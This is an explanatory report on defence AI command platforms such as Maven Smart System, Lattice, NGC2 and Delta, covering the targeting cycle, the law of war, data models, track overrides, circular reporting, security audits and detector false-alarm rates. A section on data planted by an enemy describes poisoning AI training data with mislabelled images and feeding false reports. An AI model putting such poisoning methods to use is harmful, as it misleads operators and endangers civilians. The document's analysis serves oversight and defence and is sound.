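# Defence AI command platforms: how they are built, bought and supervised

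## What a command platform does and where it came from

Command and control is the military term for how a commander directs forces: finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, giving orders and learning whether they worked. Staffs once did this with paper maps and radios, and later with a separate computer system for each part. A defence AI command platform is a single software system that combines battlefield data, supports decisions and passes on orders. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Military staffs also use these platforms to manage supply and track the readiness of units, but the most serious use is choosing what to attack, which raises most of the design questions.

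### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, often called the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, divides the cycle into six phases. The commander sets objectives and priorities. The staff studies the enemy and develops targets, and specialists work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect. The commander then approves a list of targets and assigns forces to them, units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results. The phases may overlap. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the staff follows a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

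An invented case shows who traditionally did each step. In a war between two countries, one side's drone is circling over a town near the front. An imagery specialist watching the video notices a long truck backing into a farm-machinery warehouse (find). An intelligence analyst compares the video with other evidence, such as an intercepted radio call, reports of rocket fire from the same district and older photographs of the building. The analyst concludes that the truck carries a rocket launcher and records its exact position (fix). The US doctrinal term for that conclusion is positive identification, an identification based on observation and analysis of the target's characteristics. The drone's operators keep the camera on the warehouse in case the truck leaves (track).

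A targeteer, a specialist in matching weapons to targets, now writes the target nomination, the formal proposal that the launcher be considered for attack. The targeteer checks the building against the no-strike list of protected places, chooses a weapon and a point of aim, and estimates the harm to nearby people and buildings. A military lawyer advises on the law and on the rules of engagement, the force's own orders about when it may use weapons. The commander approves the strike, refuses it or changes it (target). An aircrew flies to the area, checks that the scene below matches its orders, and releases the weapon (engage). Afterwards, analysts study new images to judge whether the weapon destroyed the launcher and what else it hit (assess).

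The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to the fast sequence as to planned strikes, but accept that the staff may know less detail about a sudden target before the attack. Time pressure could therefore already reduce the evidence behind a strike before any AI entered the process.

Each hand-off between these people takes time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled in March 2026 that before the Maven Smart System, staff moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project behind it, estimated that 97 percent of working time went into gathering data, leaving 3 percent for analysis. Both remarks appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Their complaint is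 plausible, but both men championed the system, and nobody has published a measurement to check their recollections against.

A hand-off also puts the evidence in front of someone new. The lawyer may ask how old the photographs are, or the aircrew may see a combine harvester where the analyst saw a launcher. Software that brings every step onto one screen removes the delay. It can also remove the second look, unless the designers build in approval points, where the process cannot continue until an authorised person consents.

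### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of war places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out an attack. Their fullest written statement is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as binding.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The warehouse in the invented case is ordinarily a civilian object, but it can become a military objective while it shelters the launcher, if striking it brings a definite military advantage.

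Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm to the family living next door to the warehouse counts even though they are not the target. US targeting staff follow a standard method for estimating such harm, and software can speed up the arithmetic, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding a strike by a numerical process alone. If the expected harm exceeds limits set for the region, the secretary of defense or the president decides.

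Feasible precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choosing a weapon and a time of attack that lower the risk, and warning civilians where circumstances permit. The attacker must also call off the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Of these duties, verification bears most directly on a command platform. A label on a screen is evidence that a launcher is in the warehouse, but someone still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough and what else there is time to check.

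NATO allies have disagreed about how to treat a possible target when its status is in doubt. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon has since moved closer to its allies' position with its 2023 revision of the *Law of War Manual*, which tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This matters for a command platform because someone has to decide how the software will mark a building it cannot classify.

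### Showing, recommending and directing

One product may combine three functions, and each leaves a different kind of work to the human operator.

A shared picture is a map on which everyone sees the same forces, sensors and suspected targets. In the invented case, it would show the warehouse, a marker for the launcher and perhaps the houses nearby. The operator still has to work out what the picture means and what to do. If a marker is wrong or out of date, every headquarters looking at the map will share the mistake.

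Software can go further and make a recommendation. It might nominate the launcher for attack, or offer and rank courses of action, which are proposed ways of carrying out a mission. Software that informs or recommends but does not itself release a weapon is a decision-support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. When software recommends options, the operator begins from a shortlist that somebody else's software drew up. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A ranking can also draw attention away from options that are missing from it, including waiting.

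Directing machines means turning a decision into tasks for drones, sensors or weapons. Autonomy software lets the machines carry out those tasks without step-by-step human control. If an operator orders three drones to search a district for launchers, most of the human control lies in the order, which sets the area, the time limit and what the drones may do when they find something. Control also depends on whether a message to stop will reach them.

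Wood and colleagues argue that public debate blurs such differences by treating "AI" as one thing, and that a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. They discuss software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and AI inside weapons separately. This separation is useful for judging a platform, since a test of how well the software recognises trucks reveals little about how well it ranks strikes. But a command platform also joins these functions, so a mistake in the operational picture can pass into the recommendation and then into an order.

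Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from a group critical of military AI, follows a mistake of this sort. A machine translation of an intercepted text message contains the words "launching soon". The software matches the phone to a man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, high enough to class him as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. The story is fiction written to make a case, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. But it illustrates well how a person can approve every step while relying each time on an output that nobody has checked.

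This complicates the usual vocabulary of human control, which sorts systems by where the person sits in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the drone over the warehouse cannot fire until an operator consents. With a human on the loop, the drone proceeds unless the operator interrupts it. With a human out of the loop, the operator neither approves nor interrupts. These terms fit particular functions better than whole products. A platform might label vehicles in video without anyone approving each label, yet require a commander's consent before any strike. The terms also don't indicate how much the person knows or how long they have to decide.

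### From drone video to a general platform

The Maven Smart System grew out of a much narrower project that covered only the first steps of the targeting cycle. In April 2017, surveillance drones were collecting more video than human analysts could handle, Breaking Defense (2017) reported. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, responded with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In it, he assigned the new team to automate part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State, beginning with computer vision, software that detects and classifies objects in images. The team was to add its algorithms to existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. It started with only six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the technology soon reached the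 field.

Cukor described Project Maven's aims in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, a Department of Defense news report from the project's first year. The software would look for 38 classes of objects, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" but would complement the human operator.

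Google, an early technology partner, withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, a data integration and analysis company, joined shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner ever since. "Maven" alone still means the wider Pentagon programme, which includes the computer-vision work. The Maven Smart System is the platform that takes in the results of that work along with much other data. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

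Public demonstrations show that the system now does much more than label video. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, sees which aircraft or other weapons are within reach, and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects on the same screen. A person still selects the target, as in Cukor's 2017 description, but now often from a set that software has found, and software also ranks the means of attack.

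The strongest published claim for the system's productivity comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment found that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had the support of more than 2,000. That is a very large saving in labour, even with a generous allowance for the difference between an exercise and a war. The finding does not show how the two cells compared in accuracy.

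The Pentagon has come to treat the platform as a core part of a larger aim, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Combined" refers to allies and "joint" to the different armed services, while the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Any suitable sensor should be able to pass data to any suitable weapon. If an army drone finds the launcher in the warehouse and an allied ship has the best-placed missile, the coordinates should reach the ship without a chain of telephone calls and retyping. CJADC2 is a capability that no single product provides. The Pentagon has pursued it since 2019, at first without the "combined", and progress has been uneven. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals.

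### Use at the end of 2026

The number of Maven users has grown very fast. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the plan in May 2024 was to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. The latest overall count comes from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, who said on 22 September 2026 that the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by the time he spoke. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol linked the rise to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

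That total probably understates the number of people with access today, because on 1 October a new licence opened the system to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. Some 5,500 Marines had actually used the system in the month before an August training summit, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO allies also use it.

Many of these users have nothing to do with choosing targets. The Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application, and Stanley has described other uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting (summarised in Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By Stanley's count, the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis tools (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how many people nominate or approve targets.

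The available figures on targeting are totals of strikes. Stanley credits the system with helping US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, an average of about 340 a day. Reviewers had to keep up with that pace. The total doesn't show how many of the targets were what the staff believed them to be, a question that is hard to avoid after the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

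Responsibility for the platform has shifted within the Pentagon. The department's under secretary for intelligence oversaw the project at first. In 2022 the Biden administration divided it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled imagery and the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the digital office to take over all oversight of the system. That office was recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not reflect a technical advance. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in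 late November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System programme. The office's public website listed only its chief and the chief's deputy at the time.

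## Joining the data into one picture

A platform such as the Maven Smart System has to combine data from many sources. Drone video, radar readings and written intelligence reports may all describe the same truck, but in different formats, and many of the systems that produce them do not easily exchange data. Staff have traditionally combined the data by hand. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls this "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst takes in data from several displays and types it into another system.

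A command platform replaces retyping with a data model, which is a shared set of definitions for objects, the links between them, and the actions that users or software may take on them. The people who write those definitions decide what the platform can record about an object such as a truck, and so what a commander can learn about it from the map.

### Objects, links and actions

Palantir calls its data model an ontology. *Connecting AI to Decisions with the Palantir Ontology*, by the company's chief architect, Krishnaswamy, explains the idea with an invented manufacturer of medical supplies. Suppliers, factories and customer orders are objects, and each has properties such as a name or a quantity. Links join the objects, so when a supplier fails, a manager can follow the links to every order now at risk. A military platform can treat the truck from the earlier invented case in the same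 way. Its properties might include its type, its position and when it was last seen. Links might join it to the drone that filmed it, the warehouse where it parked and the houses next door.

Krishnaswamy compares objects to nouns and actions to verbs. An action is a change that the data model permits, such as correcting the truck's type, sending a drone to follow it or nominating it for attack. The platform can restrict each action to certain users, log every use and pass the result to other systems. It can also let software prepare an action that a person must approve. The manufacturer requires this approval by default, but may allow AI processes it trusts to complete an action without human review.

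In a platform with this design, an approval point can be a setting. An auditor should ask who has permission to change it and whether the log records the change. Krishnaswamy's paper promotes a product, so it is evidence of what the software can do, but not of how any military has configured it.

Anduril's Lattice uses a looser data model. The company's *Entities overview* compares an object, which it calls an entity, to a bag of components that developers can mix as needed. An asset is something that a friendly operator or system controls, such as a drone. A track is something that sensors have observed, such as the truck, and a geo-entity is a place or area drawn on the map. Records may be incomplete, and Anduril tells developers to write software that copes with the gaps. This lets a half-identified vehicle appear on the map quickly, but an empty field doesn't show whether somebody looked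 and found nothing or nobody looked.

### One sighting, from sensor to map

Anduril's public developer documentation makes it possible to follow the truck through Lattice in some detail. The drone's camera produces only pixels. Software detects the shape of a vehicle in them and estimates the vehicle's position from the drone's location and the camera's angle. A translator program, which Anduril calls an integration, then publishes the result as a track with a unique identifier, a type and a location.

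The track must carry the name of the integration that created it and an expiry time. It also carries the time the source last changed the data, which may be earlier than the time the message arrived. Lattice accepts an update only if its source time is later than that of the existing record, according to Anduril's *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*. A message delayed by a bad radio link therefore cannot replace a newer sighting.

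Confidence is harder to represent because it can refer to several things. Anduril's *Entity*, a reference list of the available fields, includes an ellipse around the estimated position, the probability that the object lies inside it, a track quality score from 0 to 15, a count of sensor hits and the time of the latest measurement. These help a user judge how well the sensors are following the truck, but none of them gives the probability that it carries a rocket launcher.

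The track records the truck's allegiance in a field with six possible values: unknown, friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspicious and hostile. There is no value for "civilian", and "neutral" is not a good substitute because the law protects enemy civilians too. A buyer therefore needs to find out where the platform records that a person or building has legal protection.

If a second drone films the same truck, Lattice can correlate the two tracks, which means treating them as one object and using one track to represent both. Software can make the match automatically, and a user who disagrees can separate the tracks.

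The commander sees an icon. Lattice sets its shape according to the vehicle's type, and its colour and frame according to the allegiance field. The published rules for choosing an icon do not use track quality or position uncertainty, so a truck that three sensors are following can get the same symbol as one that a single camera glimpsed. The recognised types include "possible car" and "possible person", but a developer has to choose those labels to signal any doubt.

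### Where the data is kept

Maven gathers its feeds into one interface, and CSIS reports that users can switch between types of sensor on a single map. Palantir's documentation describes a live, synchronised view. This suits a large headquarters with dependable links to the classified networks on which the system runs. It also lets administrators apply access rules and keep logs in fewer places. But a user who loses the connection stops receiving updates, so an enemy has good reason to attack the links.

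For Lattice, by contrast, Anduril's *Principles* tells developers to work "local-first" and to expect that the network will sometimes be unavailable. The software processes data near the sensor and shares it across a mesh, a network in which computers can exchange data without going through a central hub. According to Breaking Defense's *Decentralizing battle data*, the Pentagon bought Lattice because sensor data traditionally went back to a hub for processing before frontline units could share it. This took time and relied on satellites and long-range transmissions that an enemy could jam or destroy. Lattice gives a unit its own translators, which covered more than a hundred types of sensor when Breaking Defense reported on it. The drone over the warehouse could pass the truck's position to a nearby missile battery even if both had lost contact with headquarters.

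A drawback of a mesh is that it holds many copies of the picture, which can differ. Anduril describes changes that users make to a record as "eventually consistent", an engineering term meaning that the copies will agree once messages have got through. Until then, two commanders may see different information about the same truck.

The Pentagon decided it needed both designs. Margaret Palmieri, then principal deputy at its digital office, told Breaking Defense that her team had begun in January 2023 by looking for one product to do everything. A series of experiments changed their minds. Headquarters needed huge amounts of information to write detailed plans over hours or days, while frontline commanders needed much less, but immediately. These needs are a better basis for choosing an architecture than a general preference for central or distributed systems, because they come from the decisions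 people have to make.

#### NGC2: layers from many firms

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's replacement for its separate command systems, combines the two approaches. The US Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) divides it into four layers: transport (radio and satellite links), infrastructure (computing equipment), data (shared records) and applications (the programs soldiers use).

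Anduril and Lockheed Martin spent months testing parallel versions of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system with two divisions. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for both, as DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reported. That layer connects Anduril's Lattice to Palantir's Foundry data platform so data can move between frontline devices and the cloud. Lockheed is still responsible for adapting the applications for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. By August the platform included more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

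Layers should let the Army replace one application without rebuilding the rest. Anduril itself argues that "no single company should control every element" of the system (quoted in Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Even so, the firm that leads the data layer strongly influences the definitions that every other supplier must use. Layers also make mistakes harder to trace. If the truck appears in the wrong place, the fault could lie in the sensor, the translator, the data layer or the application, and a different company might be responsible for each.

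The Army is extending the data layer to I Corps, whose Pacific units may be thousands of miles apart with intermittent communications. This will severely test the local-first approach, given that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 in a desert trial this summer. A new set of drones at the same trial was not connected to the platform.

#### Delta: a state-run cloud

CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces Ukraine's Delta system to 2016, when engineers in the volunteer group Aerorozvidka began building a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. The Ministry of Defence took over the system in 2023, and a centre within the ministry develops it. CSIS notes that state ownership has slowed hiring and added regulation, but that development has been faster than under the volunteers alone.

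Delta keeps its data in a cloud on servers outside Ukraine, beyond the reach of Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Soldiers connect by phone, tablet or laptop, and at the front they depend heavily on the satellite internet service Starlink. Delta therefore relies on an internet connection usually being available there, although it also has a mobile app for offline work. The scale of use suggests that this has worked well enough. Users add more than 8 million objects to the map each month and the system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to Ukrainian Ministry of Defence figures in Censor.NET's *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*. Another military would have to decide whether it could accept this dependence on foreign servers and a foreign satellite company.

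Because Ukraine controls the software, it can also share Delta without sharing its war data. LB.ua's *Німеччина першою отримає доступ до української системи DELTA* (2026) reported that a letter of intent signed in November allows Germany to adapt the system for its own forces and help develop it, but not to access Ukrainian operational data.

### Old records and lost corrections

A record can be accurate when someone creates it and wrong an hour later, so Lattice makes records expire. The limit for an ordinary record is just under 30 days, and in Anduril's sample code an aircraft track lasts five minutes unless something renews it. Developers have to choose a period long enough that a truck doesn't vanish from the map while it is parked under a roof, but short enough that its icon doesn't remain after the truck has driven away.

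Records of places can be kept indefinitely, as Anduril recommends for long-lived geographical objects. This is sensible for a runway but riskier for a building, whose use can change while its walls stay the same. The strike on the school in Minab, which involved an outdated record, shows how serious the consequences can be. Delta never deletes data, so analysts can study how the front has changed, and investigators could in principle reconstruct what users saw. Keeping old reports also means that the map has to make the age of each one obvious.

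Suppose an officer realises that the "launcher" is a combine harvester. In Lattice, the officer cannot edit the original track because the program that published it owns it. The officer can instead place an override on top of the original, giving a replacement value for a field such as type or allegiance. Any authorised user may do this for the fields that allow it, and Anduril's *OverrideEntity* states that a user who does so is asserting certainty about the change.

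Anduril's *Override entity components* explains that Lattice sends the override to every node but leaves the data at the source unchanged. The detector may keep labelling the harvester a launcher, and a separate system that reads the detector's output directly could keep showing a launcher. If two users change the same field at the same time, Lattice keeps the last change written, regardless of who had better evidence. It also keeps the origin of only the latest override to each field, so an investigator would need a separate log to find out who first marked the harvester as hostile.

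Under the rules for matching tracks, a person's decision outranks an automatic one if both are local or both are shared across the mesh, but a local decision always outranks a shared one. An analyst at headquarters might separate the harvester's track from the launcher's, but a frontline unit's software could keep them together because it had made its own local match. This rule makes sense because the unit may have the better view and may be cut off from everyone else. However, knowing that a person corrected a match is not enough to establish what a particular commander saw.

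NGC2 builds on Lattice, so its users face the same questions. They also need to know whether every vendor's application promptly picks up a change to the shared record. For Maven, CSIS describes analysts reviewing and validating the labels that AI puts on images. According to Krishnaswamy, Palantir's underlying software can also write changes back to the original systems and record which version of the data each decision was based on. Used well, those features would solve two of the problems with overrides, but they would also spread a mistaken correction further. Neither CSIS nor Krishnaswamy establishes how Maven's administrators have set them up.

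Delta's safeguard is much simpler. Each object on its map comes with an image and information about its source, so a user can contact the person who reported it and question the evidence as well as the label. This is probably the best feature of its kind in these systems, though it works only if the reporter can be reached and remembers. Users can check very few objects this way because millions are added each month.

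### One report that looks like three

Combining sources makes the picture more reliable if the sources are independent. If two observers each mistake a harvester for a launcher one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will make the mistake only one time in a hundred. But if the second report is a copy of the first, the chance that both are wrong is still one in ten.

Copies of a single report can easily look like independent confirmation. For example, a drone crew reports a launcher, a brigade mentions it in a daily summary, and an ally enters the summary into another database. A platform that imports all three may display them as separate sources, even though they all come from one sighting. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. Counting sensor hits has a similar weakness, because fifty hits from one badly placed camera may all repeat the same mistake.

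The best protection against circular reporting is a record of origin that stays with a report when somebody copies or summarises it. Lattice has fields for the integration, the type of data and an identifier from the original source, which can expose a copy if every system in the chain fills them in. Retyping tends to destroy that record, so joining the systems directly could reduce the problem as well as save time. Software can also make the reverse error and treat two objects as one. If it wrongly matches a farm truck with a launcher that left the same yard, it attaches the launcher's history to the truck, and the operator sees what looks like extensive evidence against an innocent driver.

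### Data planted by an enemy

An enemy can also cause the mistake on purpose. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a system learns from or analyses. Someone might add mislabelled photographs to the training images so that the software learns to overlook a certain vehicle. They could also feed the software false reports, forged documents or synthetic images while it is in use.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that the usefulness of these systems increases the danger, because they generally work better with more data. This encourages militaries to mix their own intelligence with commercial sources and with public ones, which outsiders can tamper with far more easily. In its example, a US operation came close to boarding a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system with access to both intercepted signals and public data had led analysts to believe that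 the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

The article does not attribute that incident to deliberate deception, so it is better evidence of the risk of combining unlike sources than of poisoning, though the consequences could be similar. A forger who understood circular reporting would need to plant a story only once, in a source that several databases copy. Checking a claim against a different kind of sensor helps, because it is hard to fake a document, a radar return and a heat signature together. It helps much less if the platform has already combined the sources into a single score that the user cannot break down.

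### Who may see what

A joined picture is valuable to spies as well as commanders. If one login gives access to all the data, a stolen password or disloyal user can expose the whole force. Platforms therefore need to identify each user, limit what that user can see and change, and log their activity.

An early version of NGC2 failed at all of these except the login. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official in the Army's information office, signed an internal memo on the prototype's security. According to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. The platform also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its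 code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". According to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the memo also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. The missing log was especially serious for a targeting system because, if someone had relabelled the harvester as a launcher, the Army might have had no way to find out who did it.

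The companies and the Army disputed the memo's significance more than its contents. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for ranking and reducing risks. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* reports that he also said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work. Prototypes normally have flaws, and such reviews are meant to find them before the system spreads, but the public evidence for the repairs comes from the organisations that had to make them.

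The Army's later practice gives some support to its account. An official told Axios that by August 2026 every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it in operations. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and isolated it automatically while staff investigated. These measures address the unchecked software, but they do not show whether the platform now prevents soldiers from opening files they have no need to see.

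Delta gives different levels of command different permissions, and the owner of a video stream decides who can watch it. Because many soldiers use their own phones, the ministry also offers software that can erase military data from a lost device. Its use was voluntary in 2024. Attackers have tried to get in by deceiving users, including with a phishing campaign in December 2022. According to the ministry, an outside company later checked Delta against more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations (Censor.NET, *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment*). The result is encouraging but difficult to evaluate because the announcement did not name the company.

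A mesh has another weakness, because an enemy who captures a frontline computer may obtain the copies of data stored on it. One response is data-centric security, which the DoD Inspector General (2025) describes as protecting the data itself and not only the systems around it. This can mean encrypting a record and attaching rules about who may open it, so that each copy keeps the protection. The inspector general found that the Pentagon was making progress in using this approach to share data with allies, but that the Air Force's design for connecting US and partner networks lacked clear standards for when it would be ready to release.

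### Why the Pentagon still has several pictures

The GAO audit shows that technology is only part of the difficulty. The audit covered CJADC2, the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its forces and allies. Officials first promoted it as linking "every sensor" to "every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that goal as unrealistic. In October 2024 a Pentagon team finally listed 12 functions that the connected systems should perform, such as tracking targets over time and sharing data with allies. GAO welcomed the list as a clearer target but found that the effort still lacked a framework. Regional commands and the armed services were still building their own systems, and officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to the whole.

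Secrecy was one of the largest obstacles. Officials often classify command data highly because it reveals where forces are or how spies obtained the information, and they struggle to loosen restrictions once they are in place. The auditors heard of a database that was critical to cooperation between the United States, Britain and Australia but carried a marking that barred all foreigners. Agreements between pairs of countries also cause problems. If Australia and Japan each share data with the United States but not with each other, the Pentagon cannot put them on the same network. Maven now includes a tool that uses a language model to search the disclosure rules and speed up decisions about what allies may see. This may reduce the paperwork, but governments that have no agreement to share data with each other would still have to negotiate one.

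Some barriers were commercial. Suppliers used proprietary interfaces, which can restrict the government's ability to connect other software, and officials at several organisations feared depending on a single vendor. The digital office told the auditors that the department would not have a single data store or integration layer for all its organisations. That is reasonable given what the experiments had shown about different users' needs, but it makes common definitions and rules for correcting errors more important.

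GAO recommended a framework to guide investment, a way to share lessons from experiments, and a plan to identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed fully with the last two and partly with the first. GAO lists all three recommendations as open.

The audit also recorded how much joined data can speed up targeting. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from one of the experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and its officials believed more advanced AI could raise the number to 5,000, or about one every 17 seconds.

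## Turning detections into proposed targets

A figure such as 5,000 targets a day is hard to interpret without knowing what the headquarters counted. It might mean vehicles that software spotted, vehicles that an analyst confirmed were the enemy's, or formal proposals for attack. These involve very different amounts of human judgement.

### From a shape to a proposal

Detection means finding that something of interest is present, such as the long vehicle at the warehouse in the invented case. Computer vision does this well and much faster than a person.

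Identification means establishing what a detected object is and whose it is. A classifier, software that sorts things into categories, can compare an image of a vehicle with its training images and label the vehicle a rocket launcher. The image alone will rarely show whether the launcher still works or is a decoy. People are harder to identify than vehicles because a fighter out of uniform may look exactly like a civilian.

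Someone then has to judge whether the object is a lawful military objective. This is easy for a working enemy launcher but harder for a warehouse, whose status can change with its use. A classifier can supply evidence, such as a record of trucks arriving at night, but it cannot show why they came. Weighing the military advantage of a strike is a legal and military judgement.

Nomination, the formal proposal of a target, is largely paperwork, and a platform can automatically fill in the object's position, its type and a suitable weapon. The nomination can therefore look complete before anyone has made the legal judgement it requires. A careful design would leave the legal section blank until a named person fills it in.

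### What a confidence score means

Developers train an image detector on pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. The program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match those labels, and applies the same calculation to new pictures. For each object it produces a box, a label and a score, often between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the user sees only the objects that score above it.

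A typical detector can assign only the labels in its training data. If "combine harvester" is missing, the software may label a harvester as a launcher, possibly with a high score. Airwars points out that changes in context and lighting can also cause mistakes. In its fictional story, software classifies four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait. The term is not a legal category and also describes many civilians.

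A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that the label is right only if the developers have calibrated the score, so that about nine in ten of the objects that score 0.9 are what the label says. Calibration can fail when conditions change, for example when an army moves a detector from a desert to a farming district full of large machinery. Even a perfectly calibrated score gives only the chance that the label is right, for example that a vehicle is a launcher, and not the chance that an attack would be lawful.

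### Why most alerts can be false

Most of a good detector's alerts can be wrong if few of the objects it examines are military. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It finds 95 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 civilian ones. That produces 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so only about 32 percent of the 293 alerts are right.

The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of objects that are military to begin with. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. If π is the base rate, s the share of true targets that the system flags and q the share of everything else that it flags, the proportion of alerts that are right is:

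sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

With the numbers above, this is 0.0095 divided by 0.0293, or 0.32. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, shows how accurate a system must be when real cases are rare. If one case in 100 is real, the system must be 99 times as likely to flag a real case as a false one for half its alerts to be right. The detector in the example is 47.5 times as likely to flag a military object as a civilian one. For half its alerts to be right while it still finds 95 percent of the military objects, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of the civilian ones.

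The share of alerts that are correct also depends on where the commander points the detector. If half of the 10,000 objects were military, as they might be on a road out of an enemy base, the same detector would give 4,750 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so 98 percent of its alerts would be correct. An accuracy figure from a test range crowded with military vehicles is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform in a search of a town. A buyer should ask how many false alerts to expect where the force will use the software.

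Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented rates for the same detector. At the strict setting, it finds 80 percent of military objects and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of civilian ones, while at the loose setting it finds 99 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent.

| Threshold | Military objects found | Military objects missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
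|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 20 | about 50 | 62% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| Loose | 99 | 1 | 990 | 9% |

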